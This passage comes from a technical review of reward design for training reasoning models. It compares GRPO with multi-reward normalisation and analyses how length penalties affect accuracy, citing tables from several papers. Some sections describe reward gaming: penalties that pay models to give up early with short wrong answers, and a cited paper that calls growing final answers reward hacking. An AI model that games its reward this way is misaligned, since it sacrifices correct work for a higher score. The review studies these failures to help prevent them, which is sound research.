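1. Within each group, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by that reward's own standard deviation.
2. Add the normalised rewards, multiplied by their weights if the developer wants some to count more.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of questions and divide by their standard deviation.

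Totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71 after the second step, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. Each group's sums already average zero, so this step in effect divides the whole batch by one number.

GDPO doesn't recover all the lost information. When three answers each total 1, two by earning only the first reward and one by earning only the second, GDPO with equal weights gives them all an advantage of zero, as GRPO does. The second reward is exactly 1 minus the first, so the two normalised values cancel for every answer. Liu and colleagues say that the advantages are non-zero in this case, which is wrong when the weights are equal.

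In larger groups, GDPO can change which answer the update favours most. The next table compares two invented groups of eight answers. An answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. The first group has one long correct answer, four short wrong ones and three long wrong ones. The second has four long correct answers, one short wrong one and three long wrong ones. The table shows the GDPO values before the batch step.

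| Group | Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, four short | Long and correct | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| One correct, four short | Short and wrong | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Four correct, one short | Long and correct | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Four correct, one short | Short and wrong | +0.77 | +1.65 |

GRPO reinforces a long correct answer and a short wrong one equally. GDPO more strongly reinforces whichever answer earned the rarer reward. This helps on hard questions, where correct answers are rare, but if short answers are rarer than correct ones, GDPO reinforces the short wrong answer more than the long correct one.

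### Mathematics under a 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three models: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained each for 500 steps on competition problems, sampling 16 answers per question. A correct answer earned one point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME:

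| Model | Accuracy before | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over limit before | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy than those trained with GRPO and kept more answers within the limit, but none of the three models got back to its starting accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost the most, 9.1 points under GRPO and 6.8 under GDPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 2.3-point difference between the methods on that model amounts to less than one question.

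On four easier sets of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better after GDPO than after GRPO or before training. For the two larger models, the methods scored within a point of each other, and GRPO was ahead in four of the eight comparisons. No run used correctness as the only reward, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the models would have gained without the length reward.

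When the smallest model was trained with GRPO and GDPO, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness declined again and its longest answers grew, while GDPO's longest answers kept getting shorter.

GDPO's tighter control of length is likely due to its normalisation, which penalises rare violations more heavily than GRPO's does. If 15 of 16 answers are within the limit, GDPO's length term for the remaining answer is −3.9. In GRPO it is about −1.5, assuming that half of the answers are correct and the overlong one is wrong.

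### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues next tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first. They kept its weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length. In a second set of runs they used a conditioned length reward, which pays for brevity only if the answer is also correct. Each cell below gives AIME accuracy, followed by the share of answers over the limit:

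| Length weight | GRPO, any short answer | GDPO, any short answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

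With the ordinary length reward, halving its weight barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points under GRPO and 0.7 under GDPO, but stayed below the starting 55.4% even at a weight of 0.25.

Cancellation explains part of this, because GRPO ignores the weight on length when the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong. But GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so a weight of 0.5 does halve the length term relative to the correctness term, and overlong answers were still below 1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to difficulty. A model learns to stop before 4,000 tokens much more easily than it learns to solve competition problems, so even a weak incentive can bring nearly every answer under the limit. The weight would then affect how quickly the model learns to stay under the limit more than how often it eventually does so.

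The conditioned reward gives a wrong answer 0 at any length, a long correct answer 1, and a short correct answer 2 if the weights are equal. A short wrong answer can therefore no longer score as high as a long correct one, and a group of wrong answers does not push the model toward shorter answers. With equal weights, AIME accuracy reached 57.7% under GDPO, above where the model started, and 53.3% under GRPO. The early fall in correctness also became much smaller. But more answers exceeded the length limit, and lowering the length weight now allowed longer answers, as expected.

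Much of the improvement came from conditioning the reward rather than from GDPO's normalisation. GRPO with the conditioned reward and a weight of 0.25 reached 56.8%, less than a point behind GDPO's best result. GDPO's advantage was mainly in length. It reached 57.7% with 12.3% of answers over the limit, while 51.2% of answers in that GRPO run were over the limit.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) get a similar condition by multiplying an answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs in meaning from the others. If quality is 0 or 1, a wrong answer earns nothing for being different. On open-ended prompts, where quality is a continuous score, multiplying had a 55.2% win rate on one benchmark, against 53.2% for adding the normalised scores, and the two methods did about equally well on two others.

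In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short programs that passed them all. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four test sets, with similar lengths. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. On the Taco problems, this reduced the share of faulty programs under GDPO from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent the new reward from interfering with the main objective.

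### Leaving out the standard deviation

A simpler way to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2 is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The advantages are then ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, in which a model must write correctly structured requests to outside software. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps, five times with each method, and averaged the results:

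| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the model earned about as much correctness reward in training as with GDPO, but it never learned the format and ended below where it started. The division scales both rewards within a group by the same number, so it leaves their balance unchanged there, but it does change the balance between groups. Reward gaps are small in groups where answers differ only in format, compared with groups where correctness differs by several points. Dividing by the standard deviation brings both kinds of group to the same scale. Without it, the groups that could teach format probably contributed too little.

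Li and colleagues found the opposite on open-ended prompts, where a learned reward model scored each answer. Leaving out the division raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. They model the reward as true quality plus noise. If the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the differences in their scores are noise, and the division magnifies that noise. They found that the division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics.

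Both results depend on where the small differences came from. In the tool-calling task, they came from the format reward, which the model needed to learn. In the open-ended task, they probably came largely from errors in the reward model.

### Does a saturated format reward dominate?

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, propose multi-reward normalisation (MRN), which is GDPO's first two steps with equal weights. They trained a small vision-language model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, with one reward for the right class and one for the right format. They normalise each reward separately because, they argue, models learn the format early, after which the format reward dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward.

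In GRPO, a fully saturated reward, which every answer in the group earns, has no effect on the update. In the example used earlier to introduce GRPO, one of four answers was correct. If all four also have the right format, their totals are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean leaves the same deviations as before, so the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58. The format reward still makes up most of the average total on a training plot.

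A format reward can distort updates only while some answers still fail to earn it. Suppose a group has one right answer and three wrong ones, and one of the wrong answers also has the wrong format. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two well-formatted wrong answers would have negative advantages if all four answers had the right format, but here the update does not make them less likely. The distortion is greater when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. If one of eight such answers has a faulty format, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38, however small the weight on format, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that weight, just as it cancels λ in a length penalty.

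MRN keeps a nearly saturated reward, such as format, at full influence until every answer in the group satisfies it. In a plain sum, the reward's influence shrinks as fewer answers fail, because its standard deviation σ shrinks. MRN removes this effect by dividing by σ. In a group of eight answers with four correct and seven well formatted, format has 66% of correctness's influence under GRPO and 100% under MRN.

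Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that MRN scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than GRPO on three sets of images. MRN may help because it strengthens the accuracy reward on hard images, where few of the eight sampled answers name the right class. The gains are small, though, and runs with different random seeds might not reproduce all of them.

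## How length penalties produce short wrong answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens more than a question needs, so developers add a length penalty to the reward for correctness. Some penalties reward a model for giving up early on questions it would probably get wrong. Others don't, but they can still lower accuracy by making a long correct answer worth little more than a wrong one.

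### The main designs

In the table below, a correct answer is worth 1 before any penalty, and L is the answer's length in tokens. M is a token limit, z is how many standard deviations longer an answer is than the average answer to the same question, and q is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The other letters set the strength of the penalty.

| Design | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
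|---|---|---|
| Cost per token | 1 − λL | −λL |
| Hard limit | 1 if L ≤ M, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Group-relative penalty | 1 − αz | −αz |
| Penalty on correct answers only | 1 − γL | 0 |
| Penalty scaled by accuracy | 1 − c(q)·z, where c grows with q | 0 |

A per-token penalty deducts the same amount for each token on every question. A group-relative penalty instead depends on how long an answer is compared with other answers to the same question, so a 3,000-token answer is not penalized if the others are equally long.

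Developers usually enforce a hard limit by stopping generation at M tokens and giving unfinished answers a score of zero. Wrong answers also score zero, whatever their length. All correct answers under the limit score the same, so the pressure to shorten ends once answers fit. The GDPO experiments also used a 4,000-token limit, but gave a separate reward for meeting it, which a short wrong answer could earn.

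Many recipes mix these designs. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, penalise only correct answers, compare each one with the other correct answers to the same question, and raise the penalty as the model gets more of its eight attempts right. With n correct answers, the penalty is

0.2 · (1 − e^(−0.2n)) · z

One standard deviation of extra length costs 0.07 if two answers are correct and 0.16 if all eight are.

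Even a penalty this small can give a correct answer a negative advantage, so that training makes it less likely. If seven of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.875, but a correct answer one standard deviation longer than the average correct one scores 0.85. Tan and colleagues also give −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum length. If seven answers exceed it and the eighth is wrong but within the limit, the eighth gets a positive advantage. They correct both errors by raising every correct answer's advantage to at least the smallest positive value in the group and capping every wrong answer's at zero.

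On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a method that penalizes length averaged 71.1% on four sets of mathematics problems, using 4,656 tokens per answer. GRPO with correctness as the only reward averaged 71.3% with 7,263 tokens. The penalized model lost accuracy mainly on the hardest problems, scoring 2.3 points lower on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points lower on AIME 2025. The method also weakens the update on any reasoning after the model first reaches the correct answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

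### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tested the simplest design on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions to grade-school problems. They trained it with GRPO on correctness minus 0.005 per token, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. Each cell below gives accuracy, average length in tokens and the average reward that these two figures imply:

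| Test set | Before training | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% / 78.4 / 0.147 | 41.6% / 48.2 / 0.175 | 35.6% / 29.4 / 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% / 97.3 / −0.334 | 12.2% / 59.7 / −0.177 | 8.1% / 39.5 / −0.117 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% / 40.1 / 0.443 | 60.7% / 25.7 / 0.479 | 54.3% / 16.6 / 0.460 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% / 41.3 / 0.772 | 92.2% / 27.7 / 0.784 | 83.9% / 17.7 / 0.751 |

Xie and colleagues don't report the rewards, so the third figure in each cell is calculated from their test averages. The reward on the training questions may have been different. The figure also leaves out the KL term, which would make the gains smaller because the KL penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

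With a length penalty of 0.005 per token, saving two tokens makes up for losing one percentage point of accuracy. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy fell by 18.3 points, but its answers were 49 tokens shorter, which makes up for a loss of 24.5 points. The reward therefore rose from 0.147 to 0.209 even though the model gave a third fewer correct answers.

Answers on MultiArith were already short and nearly all correct, so shortening them could save fewer tokens and lose more accuracy than on harder questions. By step 50, the implied reward on MultiArith had fallen below its starting value. Training may have kept shortening answers because the same parameters produce the answers to every question, and shortening still raised the reward on harder ones.

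This run was a baseline in a paper that promotes a different method, and it tested only one model and one penalty strength. The penalty was severe, since it subtracted 0.39 from the reward for the average GSM8K answer before training. The run shows that an oversized per-token penalty can do damage, but a smaller one might have done much less.

Xie and colleagues' own method compresses parts of the reasoning into vectors and penalises only correct answers, at 0.01 per written reasoning token. Although that is twice the baseline's rate, this stage of training raised average accuracy from 52.0% to 54.1% and left length almost unchanged at about 26 tokens. Exempting wrong answers from the penalty may have helped, but the two runs are not a fair comparison because the compressed model was already writing very short answers before the penalty applied.

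### Why answers shrink towards nothing

If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of λ, an attempt of L tokens that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p − λL. A nearly empty answer has an expected reward of about 0, so trying gives a higher expected reward only if p is greater than λL.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B needed a success rate of at least 39% to offset the length penalty on an average answer, and its rate was 53.9%. On GSM-Hard, it needed at least 49% but its rate was 15.3%, so an empty answer would have scored 0.33 more than its usual attempt.

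A wrong answer loses the same one point whether it has 5 tokens or 500. A model that is likely to fail can therefore reduce its length penalty by stopping early, while giving up very little. GRPO strengthens this effect when every answer in a group is wrong, because λ then cancels out. Small models and models trained on difficult problems are the most susceptible.

Penalising only correct answers removes the advantage of giving up. The average reward becomes p(1 − γL), which is never negative when γL is less than 1.

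This design can still favour less accurate answers, because accuracy usually depends on length. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 80% of the time with 4,000, and the penalty γ is 0.0001 per token. The shorter attempts earn 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average and the longer ones 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Training that maximises this reward therefore favours the shorter attempts, which are 20 percentage points less accurate. A hard limit of 4,000 tokens would favour the longer attempts.

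### How much credit a long correct answer needs

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far accuracy can fall even when wrong answers never gain from being short. For each training question, the software records the model's shortest correct answer so far. A correct answer scores 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record and gets partial credit if it exceeds that limit. A wrong answer scores 0.

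They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with four levels of partial credit:

| Credit for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
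| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

In the failed run, long correct answers earned no credit, the same as wrong ones, and training answers shrank from about 7,600 tokens to fewer than 500 within 100 steps. The four runs differed in how they scored long correct answers. In an appendix, Bian and colleagues instead attribute the shrinkage to giving wrong answers a reward of zero, but all four runs did that, so it can't explain the difference in results.

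The moving record probably made the problem worse because it can only get shorter. One lucky guess permanently lowers the length limit for its question, and since there is no partial credit, every careful solution to that question then gets no reward.

The steady rise in accuracy from the 0 run to the 0.7 run is less reliable than it looks, because two of the models spent part of their training under other conditions. Bian and colleagues resumed the 0.3 run from a checkpoint at step 100 and the 0.7 run from one at step 230. The accuracy gap between the 0 and 0.5 runs doesn't have this problem.

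A developer using their measure of efficiency, accuracy divided by thousands of tokens, would have chosen the wrong model, because the measure averages 61.4 for the collapsed model and 23.3 for the default one. Like the implied reward on GSM8K, it can rise when accuracy falls more slowly than length.

At the default setting, the method cut average length by 65.5% and slightly raised average accuracy. Some of that gain came from the model finishing answers before it reached the 16,384-token limit. Bian and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 questions into fifths by the length of the original model's answers. On the fifth with the longest answers, where many of the original answers had hit the limit, accuracy rose from 41% to 52%. On the fifth with the next-longest answers, it fell from 87% to 80%.

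ExpThink also divides the advantage by n, the number of correct answers in the group, instead of by the standard deviation. In groups that contain wrong answers, a short correct answer's advantage is 1/n above a wrong answer's and 0.5/n above a long correct one's, so correctness counts twice as much as brevity. That ratio is the same for hard and easy questions, although Bian and colleagues say that dividing by n puts correctness first on hard questions and brevity first on easy ones.

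The change shortened answers. Compared with dividing by the standard deviation, it lowered AIME accuracy from 35.4% to 28.8% but raised MATH-500 accuracy from 77.4% to 82.2%.

### Diluted baselines and mismatched penalties

In *ExpThink*, a poor choice of partial credit caused the collapse. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Dense, Not Long* that tuning can't fully solve the problem, because a reward that combines correctness and length has two structural faults. They analyse a penalty that applies only to correct answers, which receive a reward of 1 − γL, while wrong answers receive 0.

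They call the first fault the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct and have an average length of L̄. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage is

A = (1 − n/G) − γ · (L − (n/G) · L̄)

The formula compares L with only a fraction of L̄, the average length of the correct answers, because wrong answers add zeros to the average. It should use L̄ itself. If two of four answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the correct answers average 3,000 tokens but the baseline is 1,500, so even the shorter correct answer counts as 500 tokens too long. The fraction is smallest on hard questions, where few answers are correct.

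The effect on the update is milder than this suggests. The two correct answers have advantages of +0.45 and +0.25, and the wrong ones have −0.35 each. With the proper baseline for the length term, the values would be +0.6, +0.4 and −0.5. The gap between the correct answers is 0.2 in both cases, so dilution doesn't strengthen the preference for the shorter one. It does shrink the average gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7, or to 1 − γL̄ in general. That matters most when the penalty is a large share of the reward, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores much of the lost gap.

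The other fault is that a fixed γ does not adjust for difficulty. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, so the penalty subtracts more reward from them. If a developer sets γ low enough to protect those solutions, it may be too low to remove padding from answers to easy problems.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes the advantages for correctness and length separately:

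1. The correctness advantage is the answer's own score, 0 or 1, minus the average score of the other answers.
2. For each correct answer, DDCA measures how many standard deviations its length is from the average of the correct answers. A sigmoid function turns this into a number between 0 and 1, which keeps extreme lengths from dominating.
3. The length advantage is this number minus the average for the other correct answers, multiplied by the share of answers that are correct. For wrong answers it is zero.
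4. The total is the correctness advantage minus β times the length advantage.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.3, the correct answers get +0.74 and +0.60, and the wrong ones each get −0.67. The length term can no longer shrink the average gap between correct and wrong answers, and its effect is weaker when few answers are correct.

Peng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Bian and colleagues, on 2,470 competition problems. They also trained versions of DDCA without the difficulty scaling or with a length baseline that includes the wrong answers. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

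| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 85.0% / 4,662 | 21.9% / 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% / 1,921 | 86.1% / 4,166 | 25.0% / 11,202 |
| GRPO with a linear length penalty | 76.1% / 421 | 84.3% / 3,069 | 23.3% / 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% / 1,211 | 86.2% / 3,248 | 26.5% / 9,616 |
| DDCA without difficulty scaling | – | 86.3% / 3,044 | 21.9% / 8,992 |
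| DDCA with a shared baseline | – | 86.5% / 3,973 | 25.4% / 11,111 |

DDCA kept the accuracy of correctness-only training and used fewer tokens on all three sets. This is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but the evidence for the two faults it was designed to fix is weaker.

The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest set. It shortened answers there by three quarters and left accuracy nine points below correctness-only training, compared with 1.7 points below on AIME. On a second model, it cut GSM8K answers from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. If the main problem were that the penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones, accuracy would probably have fallen more on AIME, the harder set.

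GRPO's division by the standard deviation fits these results better, because it makes a length penalty strongest on questions that the model always gets right. The linear-penalty run used GRPO, while DDCA and the correctness-only run used a leave-one-out baseline without that division. The linear-penalty run therefore differs from the other two in its optimiser as well as its reward.

The shared baseline hardly affected accuracy and mostly made answers longer, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that dilution over-penalises correct answers. Removing the difficulty scaling lowered AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, but AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the drop is fewer than two questions. In a separate test of three penalty strengths, DDCA's AIME accuracy never exceeded 24.9%, so noise may account for part of the drop.

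### The case against the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), from the NVIDIA group behind GDPO, give a different explanation in an earlier paper, *DLER* ("Doing Length Penalty Right"). They argue that length penalties lose accuracy because of poor optimisation, and that even the crudest penalty works once the training algorithm is sound. Their penalty is plain truncation at 4,000 tokens, and they identify three problems that it causes or aggravates in GRPO.

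Truncation distorts advantages by turning many correct but long answers into failures. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct and within the limit, and the last is on its way to the right result when it is cut off. GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.9, as if it were an unusually bad answer. Liu and colleagues found that the variance of the advantages before training was 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit and 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit.

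Their remedy is to still subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to lopsided groups. On a 7-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy kept falling under GRPO. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length.

The experiment is more convincing than the accompanying proof, which is meant to show that higher variance makes the advantages more biased. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, and in that range the bias, under the paper's definition, gets smaller as the variance rises.

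**Entropy collapse.** GRPO's clipping usually takes effect once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. Only about 1% of tokens reached either threshold. Those that reached the upper threshold were mostly unlikely words at points where the model was uncertain, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus". These words often introduce a check or a new approach, so clipping them makes it harder for training to reinforce exploration. Liu and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. Entropy fell at first but recovered later in training.

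Training had too few useful groups, because all 16 answers to a question often got the same score. At the start, all 16 scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of the questions. *DAPO*'s filter fixes this by replacing such groups. Answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit, without the filter, but with it they shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the limit.

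The filter probably works by filling each batch with questions that the model solves only some of the time within the limit, which tend to need longer answers. Liu and colleagues instead say that without the filter, easy questions dominate the batch and teach the model to be too brief. That can't happen directly, because a group with identical rewards has zero advantages.

Liu and colleagues used the full recipe to train two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell 77%, from 10,499 tokens to 2,466. Its accuracy improved on all five test sets, including a rise from 29.8% to 34.4% on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Its accuracy also improved on all five sets, though only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024.

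These results show that a strict limit need not lower accuracy below its starting level. Accuracy might still have been higher without the limit, but Liu and colleagues report no run with the same recipe and no limit to test this.

Pass@k reveals one probable cost. The table gives the larger model's pass@k on AIME 2024, with the average time per question:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After DLER |
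|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% / 93 s | 55.6% / 24 s |
| 4 | 77.8% / 144 s | 66.7% / 27 s |
| 16 | 83.3% / 221 s | 75.2% / 34 s |
| 256 | – | 83.3% / 85 s |

Liu and colleagues present these figures as an improvement, because the trained model can make 256 attempts in less time than the original needs for one. That helps anyone who can check answers easily. But with the same number of attempts, the trained model solves fewer questions, so its range has narrowed even though its pass@1 has not fallen. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the recipe preserves exploration, which they base on the entropy of individual tokens.

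Peng and colleagues found no such loss with DDCA, whose pass@k stayed above the starting model's for every k up to 16 on AIME 2025. DDCA shortened AIME answers by only about a fifth, while DLER shortened them by three quarters, which may explain the difference.

### Whether both diagnoses can be true

The two diagnoses can both be right, because one is about which answers the reward scores highest and the other is about whether the optimiser finds those answers during training.

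A better optimiser can't fix a reward that favours wrong answers. With Xie and colleagues' penalty of 0.005 per token, an empty answer to a GSM-Hard question scored higher than the model's average attempt. With DLER's recipe, the model might have sooner learned to give empty answers. Training can also fail when the reward is sound but the optimiser is poor, as the collapse of the *OrderGrad* baseline suggests.

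Truncation is crude, but it avoids the worst design errors. It gives no reward for a short wrong answer and doesn't favour a 500-token solution over a 3,000-token one. Liu and colleagues also tried three more elaborate penalties with their recipe, and none gave a clearly better combination of accuracy and length than truncation. They conclude that the choice of penalty only moves a model along the trade-off between accuracy and length. That conclusion holds for the penalties they tested, which did not include a per-token penalty on every answer.

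Peng and colleagues' results partly support the argument that the optimiser causes the problem, since DDCA also stops dividing the total reward by the group's standard deviation. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with a per-token penalty and, separately, with truncation, using both plain GRPO and DLER's recipe in each case. None of these papers does this.

Adjusting the penalty to question difficulty appears to do more to shorten answers than to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained their models for another 150 steps with a limit of 2,000 tokens on questions that the model usually answered correctly and 4,000 on the rest. Answers became another 10 to 15% shorter. AIME 2024 accuracy stayed at 34.4% on the smaller model and fell from 55.6% to 53.9% on the larger one.

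The recipe also worked less well on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. With a looser limit of 6,000 tokens, average length fell by about 55%, but AIME 2024 accuracy dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. Accuracy improved slightly on three of the other four test sets. Liu and colleagues think the public training problems were too easy for this model, and they recovered the lost accuracy by merging its new weights with the original ones.

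## How much length correct and thorough answers need

A length penalty applies to every token, whatever it contributes. Some tokens repeat work that the model has already finished, while others hold a step or qualification that the answer needs. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys ways to measure the difference. One measure is the share of an answer's tokens that the model had written when it first reached the correct result. Every token after that point counts as waste, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a single answer but not for a medical explanation or a book chapter, where there is no such point.

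### Where the extra length came from

Length penalties became attractive partly because learned reward models favoured long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain came from within the bands. That share was 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

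Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close their length was to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Extra length can't be the whole reason, because these answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate was 53%.

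The length bias was hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. When a length penalty was subtracted from the reward, training failed to converge on two of the three datasets. On the third, the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, and the judges preferred the standard model 56% of the time. The judges may also favor longer answers, so part of that preference may not reflect a difference in quality.

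More recent results suggest that the training prompts, as well as the reward model, affect answer length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with a learned reward model on different mixtures of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, answers averaged 668 tokens before this training, 400 after training on mathematics prompts and 729 after training on chat prompts. On a similar benchmark, adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their order unchanged, so length accounts for only a small part of their scores.

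Reasoning models' outputs can grow longer even when the reward is for correctness alone. One cause is that GRPO's original formula averages the update over an answer's tokens. If two wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens have the same negative advantage, each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of the shorter one. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with this formula and found that its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. The outputs still grew when they trained on only the eight shortest of every 16 answers. They attribute this to the filter discarding long wrong answers, so that the model never learns to avoid them.

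The text that users read can also grow. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* describes a run without a length penalty in which the final answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning before them hardly changed.

 This 2025 paper treats the growth as reward hacking. With a penalty, the answers stayed shorter and the reasoning lengthened alongside them.

### The best length for mathematics and code

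Nohara and colleagues then looked for the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and one of them on programming problems as well. For each model and task, the runs used the same data and number of steps but differed in how strongly training favoured short answers. They tested the resulting policies on four sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems, with 16 or 64 answers per problem.

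In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy with a length penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the policy without one scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. Accuracy also peaked for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on all four mathematics sets under three different penalties, and on both programming sets.

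On AIME 2025, the hardest set, however, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The penalty that suits this model on AIME 2024 is therefore too strong for AIME 2025. Qwen3-1.7B also did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

The researchers also recorded the most frequent answer to each problem, called the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of answers that differ from it. Mode accuracy kept rising at lengths where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving. An invented test with two questions and ten answers to each shows how this can happen:

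| Policy | Question A | Question B | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
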